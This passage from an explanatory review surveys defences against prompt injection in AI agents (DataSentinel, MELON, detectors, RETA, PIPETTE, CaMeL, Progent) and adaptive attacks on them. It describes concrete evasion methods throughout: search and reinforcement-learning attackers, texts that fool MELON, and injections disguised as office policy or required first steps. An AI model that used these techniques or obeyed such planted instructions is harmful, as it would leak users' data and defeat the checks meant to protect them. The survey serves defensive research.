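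An ordinary model makes an unreliable test, because it sometimes ignores a planted instruction that would fool the assistant. DataSentinel therefore makes the test model easier to fool. Its training alternates between two steps. A program first searches for attack text that would control the assistant and still let the test model repeat the key. The training then adjusts the test model to reduce the quantity

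L = −ℓ(k, g(s ⊕ x_hostile)) + βℓ(k, g(s ⊕ x_clean)),

averaged over many texts. Here ℓ measures how far the output is from the key, and β sets how much weight false alarms receive. Reducing L makes the model lose the key when the text is hostile and repeat it when the text is clean.

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven tasks, such as spam detection and grammar correction, with 100 clean texts for each. The detector flagged at most 1% of the clean texts for any task and missed at most 7% of the attacks across nine existing methods. Known-answer detection without the extra training flagged 1–10% of the clean texts and missed up to 21% of the attacks from one automated method.

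The test works only if the hostile text contains a competing instruction. A scam advert that falsely claims to have passed a compliance check contains no instruction for the test model to follow, so the model can still repeat the key. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSentinel is less effective when an attacker wants the assistant to answer its existing task wrongly, as someone trying to fool an AI judge usually does.

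### A second run without the user's request

Zhu and colleagues' MELON checks whether an agent's next action depends on the user's request, as it normally does. If the agent is following a planted instruction instead, the action depends mainly on the fetched text and should stay the same when the request changes.

MELON runs the agent a second time on the same fetched text, replacing the user's request with a neutral one that asks for a summary and tells the agent to carry out any instructions in the text. Suppose Anna's agent is about to forward her password-reset message. If the second run, which did not include Anna's request, also tries to forward it, MELON stops the first run before it forwards the message.

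The two runs may describe the same action differently or reach it at different times. MELON converts each tool call into an embedding and compares the real agent's calls with every call the second run has made so far. It raises an alarm if any pair has a similarity above 0.8.

On AgentDojo, MELON reduced the average success rate of four attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 16.06% to 0.24%. The 0.24% doesn't measure how many planted instructions MELON missed, because MELON is designed to let an instruction pass if the agent ignores it. MELON raised false alarms on 9.28% of harmless tasks, compared with 61.86% for a DeBERTa classifier. When there was no attack, the agent completed 68% of its tasks with MELON and 80% without it. MELON also runs the agent a second time, which roughly doubled the number of calls to the model.

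All nine of MELON's false alarms involved users who had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues regard such requests as real security risks. That is reasonable, since a stranger might have edited the list, but the user still does not get the work done.

MELON compares only tool calls, so it is more likely to miss attacks that aim to make the agent say something. Of 66 attacks that got past it, 73% achieved their goal through the agent's answer, for example by getting the agent to recommend an expensive purchase. MELON would not protect an AI judge that only writes a verdict.

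### Why scores on one test do not predict another

Liu tested detectors on the text that an agent's tools return, such as calendar entries and confirmation messages. Liu first replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a customer service simulation, to produce outputs that were certain to be harmless. Liu then added attacks, replayed the calls, and labelled any output that changed as hostile.

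The table's middle columns show how many attacks each detector caught when its threshold was set to allow 1% false alarms on that test. The last two columns use the normal threshold and harmless AgentDojo outputs. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags anything the agent needs to read.

| Detector | Caught, BIPIA | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmless tasks blocked |
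|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% | 69.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% | Not reported | Not reported |

Detectors' rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. False alarms were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. Results on ordinary prose did not predict these false alarms. Protect AI's detector flagged 0.5% of educational web pages but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that only confirmed a password change.

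Training data explains much of this. PIGuard's training data included complete BIPIA emails, tables and code answers with attacks inside them. It also included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of those attacks and 55.8% of the ones missing from its training data, so training on the attack text did not help when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs trained its detector on agent-style material, and Liu's search found no attacks from the three tests in the public sources it checked. The Horizon-Labs detector's strong results on two agent tests are therefore better evidence of general ability than PIGuard's result on BIPIA, though the Horizon-Labs detector missed most of the BIPIA attacks.

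Detectors can behave very differently on long documents. In *LongPIBench* (2026), which includes long papers, CVs, emails and code reviews, DataSentinel flagged 54–100% of the harmless documents. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 41–95% of them, although it had flagged almost none of the harmless tool outputs in Liu's test. The original Prompt Guard flagged at most 4%, but missed 42–98% of attacks in the papers, CVs and emails. Differences in how researchers split long texts may explain some of this. If a detector reads a document in many pieces and flags the whole document when any piece looks suspicious, each piece adds a chance of a false alarm.

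A detector can also achieve a low attack success rate while raising many false alarms. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that PIGuard stopped every static attack on AgentDojo with every model they tested. But PIGuard and Protect AI's detector each reduced the agent's success on harmless tasks by a quarter to a half. PIGuard caught only 2.1% of attacks in Liu's table because Liu had raised the threshold to limit false alarms. At its normal threshold, it caught nearly three-quarters of the attacks in Liu's test and flagged a fifth of the harmless outputs.

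### When attacks are rare

Even a detector with low error rates will raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Khodayari and colleagues' lower bound for the public web was about eight affected pages per million. Suppose a detector catches 99% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that these rates are the same everywhere. The share of its alarms that are real is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f),

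where π is the share of pages that are hostile, s the share of hostile pages it catches, and f its false positive rate. In a million pages it would catch about 8 hostile ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real. An assistant that opened 100 random pages a day would interrupt its user with a false alarm about once a day and a real one about once every three and a half years.

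Even if hostile pages were ten times as common, the detector would raise only about 79 real alarms for every 10,000 false ones. For half its alarms to be real at the original rate of hostile pages, it could flag only about eight harmless pages per million. Few tests are large enough to measure a rate that low. Horizon-Labs' zero false alarms on 339 AgentDojo outputs are statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.9%. To support a claim of eight per million, a test would need about 375,000 harmless pages with no false alarms.

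The keyword search did much better on this measure. Its phrases were specific, so 43% of its matches were real, but it missed an unknown number of attacks. The share of real alarms also rises when attackers target the reader. If one email in 100 were hostile, half of the 99% detector's alarms would be real.

In practice, error rates vary between pages, and false alarms tend to cluster on pages that discuss security or have unusual formatting. If the detector makes related mistakes on similar pages, the expected total is still 10,000 false alarms, but the work of handling them might change. One exception for a familiar page template could remove thousands of alarms at once, although an attacker could then use that template to avoid detection.

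### When attackers can try again

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, also applies to detectors, where p is the chance that a single attempt gets past the detector and k is the number of attempts. If p is 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets past is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The assumption of independence fails most obviously when the attacker resends the same text. A typical classifier gives identical text the same score, so 100 copies will all pass or all fail. Similarly, if 100 companies use the same detector with the same settings, a text that passes at one company will probably pass at the others.

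The assistant may also ignore an instruction that passes the detector. If it obeyed 2% of the texts that passed, regardless of how they had passed, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would fall from 63% to about 2%. But the two steps may not be independent, because a planted instruction that reads like an ordinary work request can be both harder for the detector to recognise and easier for the assistant to accept, as the EchoLeak email was.

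Assuming that errors are independent can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Zhu and colleagues propose running MELON with many different neutral requests and averaging the results. By their formula, the chance of a false alarm is at most exp(−2n(θ − μ)²), where n is the number of runs, θ the alarm threshold and μ the average similarity expected in a harmless case. With 100 runs, θ at 0.5 and μ at 0.3, the limit is about 0.03%. But the formula assumes that the runs make independent errors, and a hundred runs of one model on the same text are likely to share some mistakes.

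### Whether a 99% filter is worth having

In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, Willison calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless" in security, because one successful attack is enough to steal a user's private data. Willison was responding to a Google DeepMind team that tests Gemini with automated attacks. The team did not expect any single defence to solve the problem and recommended combining these tests with monitoring, rule-of-thumb defences and standard security engineering. Willison also did not expect a single defence to solve it, but doubted that rule-of-thumb defences would make these systems safe enough to release.

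Defenders of filters can reply that most attackers are not so persistent. The planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected were so repetitive that even a simple filter could block most of them. A filter also forces a more capable attacker to spend time on new wording. *LlamaFirewall* also argues for running a classifier that takes little compute before a slower check. On AgentDojo, combining Prompt Guard 2 with a language model that looks for signs of a hijacked agent reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 47.7% to 42.7%.

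Filters can also alert someone to an attack, which can make retrying less effective. An attacker with 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past a filter that catches 99% of attacks, but would set off 99 alarms on average. If the defender shut the attacker out after the first alarm, the chance of success would fall to 1%, because the first attempt would have to pass. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that false positives reduce trust in a safeguard. This would weaken the benefit of alarms, because a defender who has already seen thousands of false ones is unlikely to investigate a real one.

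It is also hard to block an attacker who can create new email addresses for free. Anyone can download PIGuard or Prompt Guard 2, so an attacker who knows which detector a company uses can test attacks on a private copy without alerting the company.

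## Do defences hold when attackers adapt to them?

Most published defences against prompt injection do well against a fixed list of attacks but fail once an attacker can revise the planted text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the 12 had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests. Some newer methods train the agent to check each action against the user's request. Their developers report that attacks succeed 10% of the time or less under repeated revision, but they tested against weaker attackers.

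### How an adaptive attack works

In an adaptive attack, a person or program writes some texts, plants each one where the agent will read it, scores what the agent does, and revises the most promising texts for the next round. Suppose the stranger who wrote to Anna had a copy of her assistant to practise on. If a detector blocked the hidden paragraph, the stranger could remove whatever sounded like a command and try again. If the next version passed the detector but the assistant ignored it, the stranger could keep the general style and change the reason given for forwarding the message.

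Most early attempts fail, and an attacker who learns only that an attempt failed has to guess what to change. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model read the agent's output and rate each attempt from 1 to 10, so that their program could build on the attempts that came close to succeeding.

Researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls an attacker who knows how the defence works "defense-adaptive" and one who improves by trial and error "iterative-adaptive". An attacker can be both. The distinction matters because an attacker who has read about a defence can aim at its particular weakness instead of having to find it by chance.

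Attackers also differ in what they learn from each attempt. Some see only whether the attack worked, some also see a detector's numerical score, and those with full access to the model can inspect its internal calculations too.

### Twelve defences and four methods of attack

Nasr and colleagues work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, and their paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Ten of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaking. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they expected to work best from these four:

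- A gradient attack uses the model's internal calculations to find which changes of wording would bring it closest to the attacker's goal. The researchers found such attacks unreliable and used one against only one defence.
- In a reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes a text, sees the response and its score, and revises the text over five rounds. After many such sessions, training adjusts the attacking model so that it writes better attacks. This model also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence.
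- A search attack asks Gemini 2.5 Pro for eight new versions at a time, based on earlier attempts and their scores. It keeps a varied pool of texts so that it doesn't get stuck on one idea, and stops after 800 attempts.
- In a public competition with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but did not know that a defence might be present.

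Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the fetched text. Against these two defences, AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded at least 95% of the time. One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does little to prevent this, because the agent follows the planted instruction to fulfil that request.

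The 1% figure makes Spotlighting look more effective than it is, because it matches the result of a test in which Spotlighting was used with Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attacks succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it.

AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta SecAlign, and the search attack raised this to 96%. StruQ, another method that trains models to separate instructions from data, failed in every case the researchers tried. Most of the successful attacks on trained models in the reinforcement-learning tests imitated the developer's instructions, a weakness that Ye and colleagues later measured.

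The table shows the results of the search against defences that work from outside the model. The static attack is AgentDojo's standard template. For the adaptive rates, a scenario counts as broken if any of up to 800 attempts worked. The last column gives the share of user tasks that the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
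|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI's detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor, Google's detector | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard resisted the search best with Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks as it did without a defence. Static tests can be misleading. The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded in three-quarters of the scenarios.

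MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the same action appears. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search attack got past MELON 76% of the time without any information about its design, because some texts happened to take effect only when the user's request was present. When the attacking model was given MELON's design, it soon wrote texts that told an AI to ignore the injected instruction if it was only summarising. This kept the action out of the second run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

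DataSentinel, the detector that tests whether a model can still repeat a secret key, failed in a different way. The attacker tried to get a model that was supposed to judge a text's sentiment to decide instead whether the text was spam, or the reverse. One successful attack presented sentiment as a clue to whether a text was spam. The model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have without DataSentinel.

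### What the human attackers achieved

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search program on 29 scenarios that both attacked. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. Much of this advantage came from the number of people taking part. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The program also ran only once on each scenario, and the researchers think several independent runs would have helped it considerably.

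Most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, for example, between 0.0% and 2.4% succeeded, depending on the model. These low rates are compatible with success in every scenario, because one working text is enough to succeed in a scenario, and a rate that rounds to zero can include a few successes among many submissions.

Success rates per submission can't measure how much a defence helps. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without Prompt Guard and 23.8% succeeded with it. Prompt Guard is unlikely to have made the agent more vulnerable to injection. Different people may have attempted the two challenges, or participants may have reused texts that had worked in the other challenge.

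### Whether the attackers had it too easy

Few real attackers could send a company 800 versions of an email without someone noticing. Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers usually expect a defence to withstand an attacker who knows its design and has plenty of computing power. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day does not meet that standard.

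That reply does not help a company that only wants to know whether an attack is worth a criminal's time. But the attacks often needed few attempts. Across the models and defences, the median number of attempts before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, excluding scenarios where the attack never worked. An attacker with a copy of the same product could also make these attempts in private.

The search program also saw each detector's confidence score, which a company would not normally show to outsiders. This matters less for PIGuard and Prompt Guard, which anyone can download and run. People in the competition succeeded with less feedback.

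AutoDojo's attacker had neither of these advantages. Ma and colleagues gave it six revisions and did not tell it which defence was in place. It started from attacks in earlier research, and before each revision a language model looked at the results so far and suggested why some texts had done better than others. The attacker also had to write one text that worked for several users' requests, since someone who plants a hotel review cannot know what each reader will ask. Its score for a text x was

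S(x) = Σ 1[the agent carries out the attacker's task in case c],

where the sum runs over the cases c, each with a different user request, and the bracket counts 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is something a real attacker could observe, for example by counting the payments that arrive.

The success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% to 28.0% with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, but only to 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rate against DataFilter, a language model that removes planted instructions, rose from 12.6% to 33.4% with GPT-4o-mini. These increases show that static tests overstate protection even when the attacker has a small budget and limited feedback. The resulting rates are still far below the 71% that the search attack achieved against PIGuard, which suggests that larger budgets and better feedback matter. The two experiments used different models and scoring, so the gap does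 not measure that effect precisely.

Ma and colleagues also object that attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues often involve a person and are therefore hard to reproduce or run on a large scale. This is a good reason to use an automated attacker when comparing many defences. It barely weakens the evidence that a particular defence can fail, because one working attack is enough to show that.

Another limitation is that the researchers tested each defence "in isolation", although companies usually combine several. The paper claims that its attacks still work against combined guardrails, but gives no separate results for pairs of detectors. The closest evidence comes from tests that added outside defences to Meta SecAlign. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time against SecAlign alone, 84% when MELON was added, 82% with Model Armor and 64% with PIGuard. Combining defences helped in some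 cases, but none of the combinations came close to stopping the attacks.

The base models are no longer current, and the GPT-5 Mini results suggest that newer models may resist attacks better. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well. The competition gives this some support, because people beat scenarios that used GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini. A persistent automated attacker still broke nearly a third of Anthropic's coding scenarios when the much newer Claude Opus 5 ran without safeguards, but it was much less successful in computer use. Persistent attacks are less reliable against newer models, but by how much depends on the agent's task.

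Earlier experiments also support the overall finding. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight defences they tested, with a success rate above 50% against each.

### Why the text alone may not be enough

One text that got past Protect AI's detector posed as a note from the user. It cited a new company policy that anyone who moves a calendar appointment must record the change by deleting a temporary tracking file, and it identified a file on the company's cloud drive. An agent that followed the note would delete a file the user had never mentioned, but the note read like an ordinary office rule and did not mention hacking, secrets or the agent's earlier instructions.

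Deleting the file would have been correct if the user's employer had written the note and the user wanted the agent to follow office rules. The note was hostile because an outsider wrote it and the user had not asked the agent to delete any file. A detector cannot determine either fact from the note alone.

This limits what better training can achieve. Suppose the same note appears in many accounts and attackers planted a share q of the copies. A detector that sees only the text must classify every copy the same way. Flagging the note misclassifies the genuine share, 1 − q, and passing it misclassifies the planted share, q, so the error rate on this note is at least the smaller of the two. When most copies are genuine, passing them all produces the fewest errors but lets every planted copy through.

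He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, that several kinds of defence judge fetched text by its properties or by how a model reacts to it, and that an attacker can change the text until these signals look harmless. In one example, a command to forward a financial report became a remark about what colleagues had agreed in a meeting. The remark contained no command for a classifier to recognise, but it could still lead the agent to forward the report.

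The limit applies only to texts that honest people also write. The note about the tracking file is a doubtful example because few companies record a change by deleting a file, so a detector with more general knowledge might flag the rule. The wording of an attack usually contains some evidence that it is an attack, which is why PIGuard stopped part of the search attack. But an adaptive attacker keeps looking for texts that contain less of this evidence. Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors could flag many of the successful texts only by also flagging much more harmless text. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

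### Giving the defence the user's request

If missing context is the problem, a defence that takes the user's request into account should do better. The evidence partly supports this. DRIFT, one of the defences tested with AutoDojo, uses a language model to check whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. With GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 6.4% of the time against DRIFT and 28.0% against PIGuard. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded more often against DRIFT (9.0%) than against PIGuard (4.6%).

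These figures do not isolate the value of knowing the request, because DRIFT also limits which tools the agent may use. DRIFT also reduced completion of harmless tasks, by 18 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and from 70.2% to 45.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The adaptive attack at least doubled the static attack's success rate with every model tested, so the judging model could also be persuaded.

Knowing the request helps least when the request is vague. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much each one leaves to outside content:

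- The user states the action and all its details, as when asking the agent to change an address to one given in the request.
- The user states the action but leaves a detail to be looked up, as when asking the agent to pay a bill whose amount is in a file.
- The user leaves the action itself open, as when asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the static attack succeeded on 87.5% of tasks that left the action open, and on 63.9% and 43.3% of the two more precise kinds. With PIGuard added, the adaptive attack still succeeded more often on open tasks (54.2%) than on fully specified ones (17.3%).

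Suppose someone adds an item to the online to-do list. A judge that compares the item with the user's request will find a match, because the user asked for everything on the list. The judge would also need information that the request doesn't provide, namely who added the item and whether the user trusts that person. The same difficulty caused MELON's false alarms, all of which involved users who had asked the agent to follow outside instructions.

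### Training an agent to check its own actions

Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment (RETA), a method from He and colleagues, trains the agent to check its own actions by writing out its reasoning after it reads each tool result and before it acts. The agent has to identify anything in the result that tries to divert it from the user's task. It then has to confirm that its next tool calls follow from the user's request, which an attacker cannot change however often they rewrite the fetched text.

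To separate the effect of this reasoning from that of training on attacks, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to resist planted instructions with and without the reasoning step. Unfamiliar static attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time without the reasoning and 4.2% with it. The reasoning also helped the agent complete more harmless tasks, though still fewer than before training.

An adaptive search succeeded 57.5% of the time against the untrained model, compared with 40.0% against the trained model without the reasoning and 27.5% with it. This is more direct evidence than the DRIFT results that comparing actions with the request helps, but the comparison still fails often when an attacker can revise the text.

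The complete method adds more varied training attacks and rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. He et al. report that each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against it, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on two small models. The other defences in their comparison did much worse. On Qwen3-4B, the strongest static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

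### Why more training attacks can give less protection

The same four researchers developed PIPETTE to improve the attacks that agents train on. Some developers use an automated attacker for this training, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. To test whether the program that finds the most attacks is the best choice, the researchers ran two existing programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks.

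PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attack texts, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and attacked both copies on 40 new tasks with three methods that neither had seen in training. The most effective method hijacked the PISmith-trained copy on 47.5% of the tasks and the RL-Hammer-trained copy on 27.5%. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that this is a difference of 19 tasks to 11, so it could partly be chance. The larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the three other comparisons, which varied the model and the training method.

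The likely explanation is that the attacking programs repeated themselves. Once a program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it can earn more rewards by rewording the trick than by looking for another. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so a program can meet their requirements by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such texts may learn to resist only a few techniques.

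PIPETTE sorts successful texts by technique. A language model describes how each text diverts the agent, and a mathematical method reduces the descriptions to a smaller set of recurring techniques. The attacking program then receives an extra reward

r = h(1 − e),

where h is 1 if the text hijacked the agent and 0 if it did not, and e, between 0 and 1, measures how well the known techniques explain the text. A successful text that repeats a known technique earns almost nothing extra, while a successful new technique earns close to 1. When the two small models trained on PIPETTE's collection instead of the others, the worst success rate fell in all four comparisons, to between 2.5% and 20.0%. PIPETTE's collections were also larger, so the test doesn't show that variety caused the whole improvement.

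PIPETTE then trains the agent to make the same two checks as RETA. It also rewards individual words in the agent's reasoning and actions. A word scores well if the agent would be more likely to write it after a warning to ignore the planted text than after an order to obey it. These scores show which parts of a response went wrong, whereas a single score for the whole task can teach the agent to give up whenever something looks suspicious. After training, the Qwen3-4B agent completed 64.95% of harmless tasks, up slightly from 61.86%.

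### How far PIPETTE's results can be trusted

The table shows results for the strongest adaptive attack on the fully trained agents. This attack was a search that could try up to 248 texts on each of 40 tasks. The researchers compared PIPETTE with an earlier training method where one was available for the same model.

| Model | Without added defence | Earlier training method | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
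| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | Not tested separately | 10.0% |

The result for gpt-oss-20b is the most informative. OpenAI had already trained the model to follow its instruction hierarchy, but the search still broke 37 of the 40 tasks. After PIPETTE's training, the same search broke four. The Llama result is less informative because the search had broken only seven tasks before any training.

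A second search method, with up to 250 attempts per task, succeeded on 0–5% of the tasks against the PIPETTE-trained agents. The 0% result was for Llama, but with only 40 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%. According to Zorz, the researchers chose tasks where simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so these rates reflect known weak spots more than ordinary use.

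He and colleagues also measured how often agents finished the user's task during an attack, which revealed a drawback of Prompt Guard. One static attack imitated the markers that separate messages in a chat. With Prompt Guard protecting Qwen3-4B, this attack succeeded only 0.24% of the time, but the agent completed just 16.19% of its users' tasks, compared with 31.90% with no defence. With PIPETTE, the attack succeeded 1.43% of the time and the agent completed 58.10% of the tasks.

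The agent did so badly with Prompt Guard because the software discarded the entire tool result whenever Prompt Guard flagged it, including the information the user needed. Without an attack, the agent completed 63.92% of tasks. An outsider who cannot control such an agent may still be able to stop it from working by planting text that the detector is sure to flag.

The main weakness of the PIPETTE tests is the attacker. A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the revised texts, while Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker also received no instructions about PIPETTE's design, so it adapted only by learning from its failures. He and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a larger budget might succeed more often.

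An attacker who knew about the two checks could try to make a harmful action look like part of the user's task. The text that beat Prompt Sandwiching did this by presenting the attacker's task as a necessary first step. PIPETTE's varied training may have prepared its agents for that approach, but the tests do not include an attacker who deliberately used it. Knowing MELON's design raised attackers' success rate against it from 76% to 95%.

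## What limits the damage when detection fails?

Detectors and training sometimes fail to stop a model from obeying planted instructions. Developers can limit the damage by assuming this will happen and restricting what the model can then do. Ordinary program code controls whether an email is sent or money is transferred, and an attacker can't override it with planted instructions. In tests, such restrictions have sharply reduced successful attacks on agents' actions, sometimes to zero, but the agents also completed fewer tasks. The restrictions don't help when the harm lies in what the model writes, such as a false verdict or a misleading summary.

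Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, argue that injection in an agent with tools is "an authorization problem, not a content problem", because the damage comes from an action that nobody with authority approved. On this view, Anna's assistant needs a rule that keeps her password-reset messages in her mailbox unless she asks to send one, but it doesn't have to recognise the stranger's paragraph as hostile.

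### CaMeL: planning without reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides an agent's work between two language models. A planning model reads the user's request but never sees fetched content, which goes to a reading model that has no tools. A program called an interpreter carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) traces the division between two models to a design that Willison proposed in 2023.

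Suppose Anna asks her assistant to send the March payroll file to her accountant, at the address in his latest email. The stranger has sent her an email under the accountant's name, with a hidden paragraph. CaMeL would handle the task like this:

1. The planning model receives Anna's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds the accountant's latest email, extracts the address, opens the payroll file and sends it to that address.
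2. The interpreter fetches the email and stores it. The planning model does not see the text, so nothing in the email can add a step to the program.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the reading model and asks for an address. The hidden paragraph may order this model to forward Anna's password-reset message, but the model has no mail tool. It can only return a wrong answer, such as the stranger's own address.
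4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from an email, and labels the payroll file with the people who may read it. Anything the program computes from these items inherits their labels.
5. Before sending the file, the interpreter checks the labels against a security rule. If payroll data may go only to people with permission to read it, the interpreter blocks the transfer to the stranger.

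The fixed program stops the stranger from adding an action, but only the labels and rules stop the stranger from redirecting an action that Anna requested. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that without the rules, 138 of 141 attempts in one category of attack succeeded when CaMeL ran on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the rules on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

A fixed program also gives little protection if the user's request lets someone else control the agent. When the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a loop that could call any tool named in the file. Without the rules, an attacker who could write to the file controlled the agent.

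### CaMeL's results and gaps

In its designers' tests with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, versus 84% for an unprotected agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. It used almost three times as many tokens. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. AgentDojo did record two successes, which *The LLMbda Calculus* explains. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a document to which the attacker had added text. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's check wrongly counted the quotation as obeying the attacker.

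Other researchers have measured a larger drop in completed tasks. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw is a rival defence, and its developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test, which may explain part of the difference. The choice of model also matters, because the planning model has to write a program to handle data it has not seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it needed a description of the format of each tool's results.

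Attackers can still influence a CaMeL agent in less direct ways. If the program replies to an email only when it is urgent, for example, the email's author can affect whether the agent replies. The agent's behaviour can also leak information. If a program downloads a file only when a private email mentions a merger, whoever runs the file's server can learn about the merger from the download. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two similar leaks. The interpreter can miss some of these leaks because it may label a value as trusted even though untrusted data determined it.

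A larger gap appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to read a database, and one to send messages. A user asked the system to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address.

The coordinator followed its original plan, but it pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its planning model processed the planted instruction as part of a trusted request. The agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the outsider. The researchers then made the coordinator pass fetched data separately, so that the next agent's planning model could not see it.

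They compared the designs in 949 attack tests on each of five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL alone, and never with the separate channel for data. These were static attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL.

### Progent: a rule for every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call before it runs and leaves the agent as it is, whereas CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so a language model proposes rules that let the agent read emails and post to Slack. A later rule allows Slack messages only to the user's own account.

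One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The agent obeys and calls the email tool, but no rule allows that call, so Progent blocks it. The agent receives an error message and goes on to post the summary.

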